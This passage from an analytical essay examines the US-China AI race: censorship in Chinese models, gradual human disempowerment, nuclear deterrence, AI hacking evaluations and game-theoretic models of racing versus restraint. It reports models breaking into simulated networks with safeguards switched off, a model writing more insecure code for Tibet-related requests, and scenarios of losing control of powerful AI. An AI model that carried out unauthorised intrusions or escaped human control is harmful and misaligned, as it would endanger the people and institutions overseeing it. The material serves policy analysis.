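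The country where a model is built clearly affects how it talks about politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models censored more even in English, which suggests that censored Chinese text in their training data is not the only cause. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The centre belongs to a government that competes with China, but its finding is consistent with the refusals that Pan and Xu counted.

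American models have political leanings too. Maarten Buyl and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), had models describe several thousand political figures and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Western and non-Western models differed, but American models also differed from one another, and a single model could judge the same person differently in Chinese and in English. The US government also has views about what AI should say. Arbel and Tokson note that the White House's 2025 action plan called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI safety.

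Political training can have unintended effects. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious security flaws about 19% of the time, but about 27% of the time when the request mentioned a customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be a side effect of the model's political training than deliberate sabotage. For a business, such flaws could matter more than the model's answers about history.

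Users of an open model can try to remove what they dislike. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Retraining takes skill and money, and a hidden fault like the one CrowdStrike found is much harder to remove than an open refusal. Still, if a school system in Kenya or Brazil can compare American and Chinese models and adapt either, it is far less exposed to one government's opinions than it would be if only one country had advanced AI.

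Such countries may not want to take sides. Bennett School (2026), from the University of Cambridge's school of public policy, argues that the arms race metaphor harms them by making AI seem like a choice between the two great powers. Access to several good models probably matters more to most of them than which country released the best one first.

### Gradual disempowerment

Several countries could share advanced AI peacefully and their people could still lose control of the future. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas have so far needed human minds to spread. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to look after them.

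A series of reasonable decisions could leave people with little influence over how their country works, even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it. For example, a bank might let AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes. A ministry might let AI draft rules because its rivals abroad work faster, and voters might ask AI to explain those rules because they have become too complicated to read. These changes also reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to please them, and those companies can use the same AI to argue against restrictions.

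Competition between countries makes it harder to stop people from losing influence to AI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the record of a workshop on the future of AI, lists as risks both national decline from adopting AI too slowly and the gradual displacement of human decision makers from adopting it too much. A government that guards against one moves closer to the other. Ding's theory and Narayanan's advice both favour rapid diffusion, which makes sense for a country that wants to grow but could also speed up this loss of influence. The leading country has no special protection, since it may have handed more decisions to AI than any other country to get there.

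People might keep their influence in other ways, such as by owning shares in AI companies or voting to tax them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, which would leave people with important jobs. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that property and votes protect people only as long as the state respects those rights, and a state that no longer needed its citizens might stop. Human supervision could also become a formality if a reviewer took three days over a decision that a foreign competitor's AI made in three seconds.

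Their argument is mostly theoretical, but states that live on oil offer a partial test. Many of these states need little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. Norway, an exception, was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has put much of the money into a public fund under parliamentary control. Strong institutions may therefore help a country keep its people in charge, whether it builds advanced AI itself or buys it from abroad.

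## What is a military lead in AI worth?

AI could give one country stronger armed forces than its rivals even if the rivals had advanced AI too. How much stronger depends partly on whether military AI is more like the atomic bomb or the stealth bomber. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that there is no slightly worse version of the atomic bomb that destroys only half a city, whereas a country without stealth bombers still has other bombers.

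At first, even the atomic bomb mainly made it much easier to destroy a city, which conventional bombers could already do. In March 1945, about 280 American bombers killed roughly 100,000 people in Tokyo with incendiary bombs. That August, a single bomber did similar damage to Hiroshima with an atomic bomb.

Most military uses of AI resemble the stealth bomber, in that a lead helps but does not make a military invulnerable. A military with a slightly worse model recognises slightly fewer tanks in satellite pictures, or loses slightly more drones to jamming. Weaker opponents can also adapt. In 1999 Serbian forces shot down an American stealth aircraft with a type of Soviet missile from the early 1960s, though they never shot down another.

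But a few military tasks only succeed above a certain threshold. An attacker that finds nine of its enemy's ten missile submarines still risks losing dozens of cities, while one that finds all ten might risk very little. A small improvement in AI that gets a country past such a threshold could have an enormous effect, even without the overnight takeoff that Scott Alexander has in mind.

### Four years with the only bomb

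Experts and officials often compare superintelligence with nuclear weapons, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. If the comparison holds, the American nuclear monopoly is evidence against expecting a lead to bring dominance. Only the United States had the bomb from 1945 to 1949, but it gained little from it after Japan surrendered. The Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to West Berlin. President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the blockade lasted until May 1949. West Berlin survived because American and British aircraft brought in food and coal.

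One reason is that the United States had few bombs: about 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself force a surrender. The arsenal reached about 170 bombs that year, just as the monopoly was ending.

American leaders also misjudged how much time they had. The CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely test its first bomb in mid-1953. The test came in August 1949, and the bomb was a close copy of an American design that spies had stolen.

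The monopoly may have achieved more than these crises suggest. It might have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, though nobody can be sure that Stalin wanted one. Superintelligence could bring many new weapons at once, along with robots to build them, so its owner might not be short of weapons for as long as Truman was. But they would still have to build the factories, and then the weapons, before their rivals caught up.

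### How AI could threaten nuclear deterrence

A country can deter a nuclear attack if it could still destroy the attacker's cities afterward. So the United States, Russia and China hide some of their missiles in submarines, and Russia and China also move others around on trucks.

AI could help an attacker find these weapons. It might detect a submarine by combining faint signals from thousands of underwater sensors, or follow mobile launchers in satellite images. The United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class submarines in service into the 2080s. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, the technology would advance by a century of ordinary progress by 2040, when the submarines would still have decades left to serve.

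The attacker would also need to stop any missiles that survived. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. AI might also hack the enemy's command system, so that the order to retaliate never reached the crews. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise worry that a state that controlled superintelligence could gain a strategic monopoly on power. They expect rivals to deter one another from trying, much as the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence.

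James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks a country would find it extremely hard to escape nuclear deterrence even with superintelligence. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, he argues that a threatened country has many ways to protect its deterrent, even if it has no AGI of its own.

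| What AI might do for the attacker | How the other side could respond |
|---|---|
| Find submarines | Move them to lakes that enemy ships cannot reach, such as Lake Baikal, or hide weapons on the seabed |
| Find mobile launchers and bombers | Build decoys, keep some aircraft in the air and hide spare weapons underground |
| Intercept missiles | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver bombs by torpedo or smuggling |
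| Disable command systems | Disconnect them from outside networks and send orders in random codes printed on paper |

Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances underwater, partly because of American missile defences. The Soviet Union also built a system known as "dead hand" to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

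Such countermeasures could cause a disaster. An automated system might launch by mistake, and a government that found a foreign nuclear bomb hidden in one of its ports might go to war. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive.

Some of Fearon's examples also support the other side. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked several airfields. Fearon cites this as evidence that a determined country can get weapons past its enemy's guards. But some of the bombers that Ukraine hit could carry nuclear weapons, so the attack also showed how cheap drones might destroy part of a nuclear force. Disconnecting a computer from outside networks doesn't fully protect it, since the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2009, reached machines with no internet connection, probably on USB sticks.

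The biggest gap in Fearon's argument is the time a rival would need to respond. Moving submarines, building decoys and replacing command systems could take years. If AI made an attacker much stronger within months, its rival might know what to do but not have time to do it. However, the attacker would need that time too, to build and install the sensors, drones and interceptors.

### When would a first strike be safe?

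Missile defence has to be almost perfect when the missiles are nuclear. Aschenbrenner gives the example of Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through.

An attacker could do better by combining a first strike with missile defence. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, each with the same independent chance of surviving the strike and then of getting past the defences. The percentages in the first two columns are invented.

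| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted after launch | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 0.75 | 53% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |

With 99% success at both stages, the attack begins to look possible, so Aschenbrenner's scenario is worth taking seriously. But real failures would not be independent. If a new kind of decoy fooled the sensors once, it would probably fool them every time, and dozens of warheads might survive. Even a 5% chance of such a mistake would be a greater danger than the 3% in the table.

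The attacker could not rehearse the strike to see whether it would work. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the chance of success for a single attack with thousands of uncertain steps. He also cites Edward Geist's argument that an enemy with enough decoys could make combining all the sensor data too hard for any computer.

For a first strike to be safe, the attacker would need to locate nearly every weapon at the same moment, destroy them before anyone could launch, and intercept the few that remained. The strike could still fail if the rival had noticed the preparations and hidden more weapons. The attacker would also have to be confident beforehand that all this would work and that no other nuclear power would respond. A country decades ahead in sensors, robotics and manufacturing might conceivably meet these conditions, but one whose AI models were a few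 months ahead almost certainly would not. Even so, Rendall and colleagues warn that an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to use its own weapons in a crisis.

North Korea shows how much protection even a small nuclear arsenal gives. Its population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny. Yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not been able to stop North Korea's weapons programme.

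### Hacking as a test case

Researchers can test how well AI attacks computer networks, though they can't test a nuclear first strike. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, December 2026). The institute had not planted any weakness for them to find. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

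Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model typically needed about 15 hours and $168 to complete the test. It also built and repaired its own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its earlier simulated networks. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

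On this one network, the newer models had an ability that the older one entirely lacked, an advantage much like having the only atomic bomb. But the underlying skill has been growing fairly steadily. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the AI of a country six months ahead could complete cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival's could. That difference could decide whether a particular network is safe, even though both countries have capable hacking systems.

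Hacking ability has also spread quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that an OpenAI model soon reached a similar level, and that AISI attributed this to general gains in reasoning, coding and autonomy. If so, any company that builds a better general model will probably also make it better at hacking, even without intending to.

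China was not far behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 American and British government testers gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 an overall hacking score of 32.2%, while the best American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's June model, Claude Mythos 5, though neither completed the institute's hardest network. The two comparisons used different tests, but they suggest that a wide gap in scores can represent only a few months of progress.

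Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the ability has spread well beyond the Chinese government. In July AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare.

### What a few months' lead allows

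A defender can use a lead in AI to find flaws in its own software before attackers have AI good enough to find them. If attackers are five months behind, an organisation that finds and fixes its flaws within two months finishes three months before they catch up, but one that takes a year is exposed for seven months. The lead is therefore worth most to countries whose hospitals, power companies and armies update their software quickly.

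Software companies have already made good use of AI. In one month of 2026, developers fixed more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI currently helps attackers more, because defenders cannot use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Criminals seldom care what breaks, but a hospital that lets AI change its systems might shut down its own wards.

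Most attacks do not require the best models. In November the same agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). An American lead at the frontier does little to protect companies that have not installed last year's security updates.

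A state that wants to attack has other uses for a lead. It could copy a rival's weapon designs, which would stay useful for years. It could also plant backdoors in the rival's military networks and save them for a war, but it would lose them if the rival found them or replaced the software. A country that stayed six months ahead might keep finding new ways in.

Hacking helps most in a war if the army can exploit it immediately. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's forces relied on. Ukraine began receiving Starlink satellite terminals within days, and Russia failed to capture Kyiv.

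If both sides can hack well, neither can be sure that its own weapons will work. Fearon suggests that this could make war slightly less likely, since a complicated attack would be riskier to start. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems, and that both sides might then expect to win. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often governments assume that their networks are secure.

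### From a better model to a better army

Britain invented the tank and first used it in battle in 1916. In 1940 Germany defeated France with fewer tanks than France and its allies had, largely because it concentrated them in special divisions, gave them radios and trained their crews to work closely with aircraft. An army with the best AI could make France's mistake of using new equipment to fight in an old way.

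Militaries also take a long time to put new weapons into service. The United States chose the design of its F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. If one country develops a new military AI a year before its rival but takes five years to deploy it, while the rival takes three, the rival's forces will have it a year earlier. Militaries can deploy software faster than aircraft, particularly in wartime, but they can only update drones they already have.

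AI might speed up procurement by designing weapons and running factories. Fearon thinks the most important military advantage may go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry much more efficient than anyone else's. Whether a country can do this depends heavily on how well its government can settle disputes between officials, companies and branches of the armed forces. China's large manufacturing sector could help it do this even if American models stayed ahead.

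Most wars also have limited aims, and governments give up when a war takes more lives and money than those aims are worth to them. The United States had about 300 atomic bombs when the Korean War began in 1950, and the Soviet Union had a handful. American leaders did not use the bomb, partly because they feared a wider war. After three years of fighting, the war ended with the front line close to the prewar border. In Afghanistan the United States spent about $2.3 trillion over 20 years, but the Taliban returned to power.

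AI could weaken this limit. If robots did most of the fighting, fewer soldiers would die and voters might tolerate a long war more easily. A government could then pursue aims it would once have abandoned, but a modest lead would not make a defeated country much easier to govern.

### Which wars could a lead decide?

A lead is most likely to decide a war against a country without nuclear weapons or a strong ally. In 2020 Azerbaijan used drones to help defeat Armenian forces in 44 days and recapture much of the territory in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. It had bought its best drones from Turkey and Israel. Having the drones and knowing how to use them mattered more than having invented them. A smaller country could win a war using American or Chinese AI, so which countries the builder sells to might matter as much as its own army.

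Between nuclear powers, a lead could affect fighting at sea, in space or over disputed territory, but it would not make invading the other's homeland safe. Fearon compares such conflicts to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so the outcome depends partly on which side cares more about the dispute.

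Taiwan is the most dangerous example. China claims the island, and the United States might defend it. A Chinese lead would help most in the first days of a war, when better targeting could help China hit American ships and air bases in the western Pacific. Fearon notes that those forces are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The United States could reduce the danger by dispersing and hiding them, but only if it did so before the war began. An American lead could help blind China's command networks and find its invasion fleet.

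If both sides had similar AI, it would probably favour Taiwan. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. An invasion force would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea in ships that drones, missiles and mines could sink. China could blockade the island instead. Taiwan imports almost all its energy, so a blockade would test endurance over weeks or months, and the outcome would depend less on better AI than on fuel reserves, ships and other countries' willingness to break through.

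China would also choose when to attack. It could prepare in secret and strike when its AI was strongest or before American forces had installed theirs, whereas the United States and Taiwan would have to be ready all the time. A lead of a few months is therefore worth more to Beijing than to Washington if Beijing has decided to invade. An American lead would mainly make invading less attractive. Which country leads could matter a great deal to Taiwan's 23 million people, but it would matter much less to the security of the American or Chinese mainland as long as both countries could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

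## Does trying to be first make the bad scenarios likelier?

Building AI safely takes time. A company has to test each new system, look for hidden goals and fix what it finds before it lets that system help build the next one. If a rival is close behind, every week of testing makes the rival more likely to finish first. The company can save time by testing less, moving staff from safety to capabilities, or using a system it doesn't fully understand.

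A race adds danger when competitors gain speed by giving up precautions, but they can also speed up without doing so. For example, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged its AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Staff can spend the extra hours on safety too.

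### How a race erodes caution

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a certain ability and chooses a level of precaution between 0 (none) and 1 (every precaution available). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution finishes first. The winner's level of precaution is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 70% chance.

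A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins safely, and when e is 1, each team thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead in ability by an amount d. The leader will choose a precaution level of d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1. If the leader chooses a level s, the follower can overtake it with a level just below s − d, and would then score about s − d, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is more than d/e, so the leader can't go above that without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

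With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader takes only 30% of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution. A bigger lead also makes the leader more careful.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can also increase the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they found that information can make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have complete enmity and their abilities fall at random between 0 and 1. If neither team knows either team's ability, each chooses a precaution level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both abilities are public, the leader's precaution level equals its lead, so it takes hardly any precautions when the race is close. The lead averages one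 third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67%.

This result is about knowing how capable a rival is. Knowing how careful it is could have the opposite effect, since a team that saw its rival taking precautions would have less reason to skip its own. But inspectors who check a team's precautions may also reveal its capabilities.

The model also assumes that the first AI decides the whole outcome, that every team has to race, and that a disaster is no worse than a bitter enemy's victory. A government that feared extinction more than defeat would be more cautious than the teams in the model.

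### When would both countries rather hold back?

Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by taking less care. Exactly one gets AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which covers losing control of the AI, its misuse and war between great powers.

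A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average from its better chance of coming first. If that gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each will accelerate whatever the other does. If it is less than c, they are in a coordination game, in which each wants to hold back as long as the other does.

For example, suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%. The gain from accelerating alone is then 0.3 × 60, or 18 points. The table shows one country's average score when the loss is below 18 points and when it is above 18.

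| Cost c | Neither accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 42 | 78 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 22 | 58 | 40 |

At a cost of 10, accelerating alone scores 78, compared with 70 for mutual restraint, so a promise to hold back would probably fail. At a cost of 30, accelerating alone scores only 58, and neither country has a reason to break the promise. But in both rows, a country that expects its rival to accelerate does better by accelerating too, so two governments that dread the outcome can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

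The assumptions make holding back alone look especially pointless. Under them, both countries face the full risk as soon as one accelerates, even if the careful one gets there first, and a second reckless country adds no risk. If a careful winner were actually safer, holding back alone would have some value.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and both countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaks an agreement. The threat works best when AGI is probably many rounds away, because a country that cheats has more future income to lose. It does little to deter cheating if both governments expect AGI next year. The threat also works only if both countries earn more per round at the normal pace than they would if both accelerated, which is uncertain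 because faster progress brings better products sooner.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the outcome depends on how careful the winner is. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, and pausing for maximum safety. A state that pauses can still come first, but less often. A safe win scores 1 and a safe loss scores 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing. If control is lost, every state loses C, which can be more than 1. The parameter σ measures uncertainty about the technology. The higher it is, the less a given advantage in capability or speed helps a state win.

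When the two states are equally capable, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these thresholds for C:

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Both race if C is below | Each pauses even if its rival races if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, both states prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it thinks the other will. In the first row, a pause can last only if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing is less likely to bring victory. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier, so people who exaggerate the value of coming first make an agreement harder.

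A clear lead creates a different problem, because the leader's restraint can tempt a follower that fears losing the race more than it fears losing control. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and one state is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the boost of 0.15 that racing gives. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it would still have a 62% chance of winning if the follower raced. The follower races, because the leader's pause gives it its best chance to catch up. Both pause only if C is above 3.6.

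Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as a worse outcome than they used to, which would make a moratorium likelier. They cite a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, and the new government safety institutes. But Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and American polls don't measure opinion in Beijing. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. The condition they derive for a moratorium is more convincing than their claim that governments are close to meeting it.

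The 15% risk is also a guess, though it draws on expert surveys. The model assumes that pausing removes the risk entirely. If a careful project could still lose control, pausing would protect states less.

### The trap in the case for racing

Most advocates of a race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs but argue that they imply a race is likely to end in war, loss of control or tyranny at home.

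If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, every nuclear power would see a rival's project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to beat them. The United States might keep its project secret, but spies could notice the power use, the chip purchases and the disappearance of well-known researchers. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety.

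Loss of control becomes more dangerous because an AI strong enough to defeat the Chinese army is also strong enough to defeat the American one. It also becomes more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires very fast progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the AI. Scott Alexander gave much the same reason.

A race also makes it more likely that a few people will seize power at home, because the public would have little say in a project that had to be quick and secret.

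Katzke and Futerman conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, which is another name for Abraham and colleagues' coordination game. In their example, both countries score 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The paper's table seems to swap the other two scores, since as printed, cooperating would always be better. With them switched back, a country that races alone gets 2 and one that cooperates alone gets 0, which fits the argument.

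The argument works against people who believe in a permanent, total victory. It is weaker against someone who expects a large but not decisive advantage, because rivals would have less reason to go to war. A government might also prefer racing to mutual restraint even when the dangers are more than negligible, for example if it expected a 5% chance of catastrophe and enormous gains. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case where the United States would rationally go ahead. They assume it expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, building is less risky.

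### Attack and sabotage

Governments have seriously considered using force to stop a rival's technology. In 1963 American officials discussed destroying China's nuclear facilities and raised the idea with the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. Iraq responded by putting far more people and money into a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

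A government could start with a smaller attack on an AI project, such as corrupting the software that trains a model, cutting the power to a data centre or hitting it with a few conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman think these options could make an attack more tempting, because the attacker might hope for a limited war. They cite a war game about AI races in which players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

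Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will prevent such a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they call their proposal "mutual assured AI malfunction". Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to disable its project, first by spying and hacking and, if that failed, by attacking power plants or data centres. Since each state would know this, none would try. The three want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to put large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

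If such sabotage were reliable, it would make being first less valuable and so weaken the motive to race. Sabotage might even be getting easier, since the best models can already break into a hardened company network unaided. But threatening sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence, in which a country threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. A saboteur has to strike first, on uncertain evidence about what is going on inside someone else's computers. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison soon after the paper appeared.

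Governments would also find it hard to decide what should trigger an attack. A country could make a dangerous advance with better algorithms and no unusual increase in computing power, and a data centre that serves chatbots looks much like one in which AI is designing its successor. Governments might therefore set the threshold too high and act too late, or set it too low and bomb each other over ordinary products. Sabotage also usually causes only a delay. A country whose data centre failed might build several smaller ones underground, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after the Osirak attack, and its rivals would then not know how far it had got.

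A bid for dominance by either the United States or China gives the other a reason to attack. The danger depends on how large an advantage the leader seems about to gain and how sure its rival is that the leader will use it, and not much on which country is ahead.

### Would a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the most important reply, that a country far enough ahead can stop to fix its mistakes without losing its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since in its model the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows. But racing doesn't necessarily increase a country's lead. If China speeds up as much as the United States does, the gap stays the same and both have less time to be careful.

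Some policies could increase the American lead without speeding up American development. Better security makes models harder to steal, and export controls slow a rival down. In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to tighten restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such measures give American companies more time, but that time can make the bad scenarios less likely only if the companies or the government choose to use it for safety.

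Katzke and Futerman object that a rival facing certain defeat is the one most likely to attack, so a comfortable lead might provoke a war instead of allowing a careful pause. This would be a serious problem if China believed the leading country was about to dominate it permanently. The public evidence suggests China is mostly trying to stay close behind and put AI to use, so a moderate American lead may be fairly safe for now. An openly declared American sprint to superintelligence could change that.

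Anthropic and Amodei reply that restraint could hand the lead to authoritarian governments. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues. But he finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should expect the United States to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make factories, energy and alliances irrelevant.

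One online simulation of an American-Chinese race slightly favoured racing. It puts the average risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if the United States wins the race and 20% if China does. If the United States drops out and China builds advanced AI alone, with less pressure, the risk is 15%. Outcomes are scored from 0 for extinction to 1 for success by an international project. A controlled AI scores 0.95 if the United States wins the race, 0.80 if China wins it and 0.85 if China builds it without a race. On average, racing scores 0.754 and dropping out scores 0.722.

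That difference is small and depends partly on the method. The simulation treats the two countries' arrival dates as almost independent, so the United States comes first only slightly more than half the time despite being a year ahead. If it came first 80% of the time, racing would score about 0.81. On the other hand, the simulation compares racing only with America building nothing, and leaves out the slower, more careful American project that most critics of racing would prefer.

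It does include the possibility that the United States persuades China to join an international project, which has only a 2% risk of catastrophe. Giving up the race to attempt this is better than racing if the attempt has at least roughly a 13% chance of success. That threshold rises to about 35% if the United States has an 80% chance of winning the race. The choice therefore depends heavily on how likely China is to agree.

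### A worked comparison

A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows how much depends on one's opinion of the rival. Let a country score 1 if it gets controlled superintelligence first, v if its rival does, and 0 if either loses control. If the country races, it has an 80% chance of finishing ahead of its rival, but there is a 20% risk of losing control whoever finishes first. If it holds back, it has a 40% chance of finishing first and the risk is 10%. The expected scores are:

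Racing: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2v) = 0.64 + 0.16v

Restraint: 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6v) = 0.36 + 0.54v

If the country thinks its rival's victory would be half as good as its own (v = 0.5), racing scores 0.72 and restraint scores 0.63. If it thinks the rival's victory would be 90% as good, restraint scores higher, at 0.85 to 0.78. They tie when v is about 0.74. Two people who agree on every risk can therefore still disagree about racing, because one of them thinks a Chinese victory would be much worse than the other does.

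These figures assume that the risk halves whoever wins, so the rival must also become more careful when the country holds back. If the rival keeps racing at a 20% risk, the country's restraint makes only its own victories safer. Its score then falls to 0.36 + 0.48v, which beats racing only when v is above about 0.88. If both countries hold back and the first country has a 60% chance of finishing ahead, its score is 0.54 + 0.36v, which beats racing whenever v is above 0.5. An agreement to hold back is therefore much easier to justify than holding back alone.

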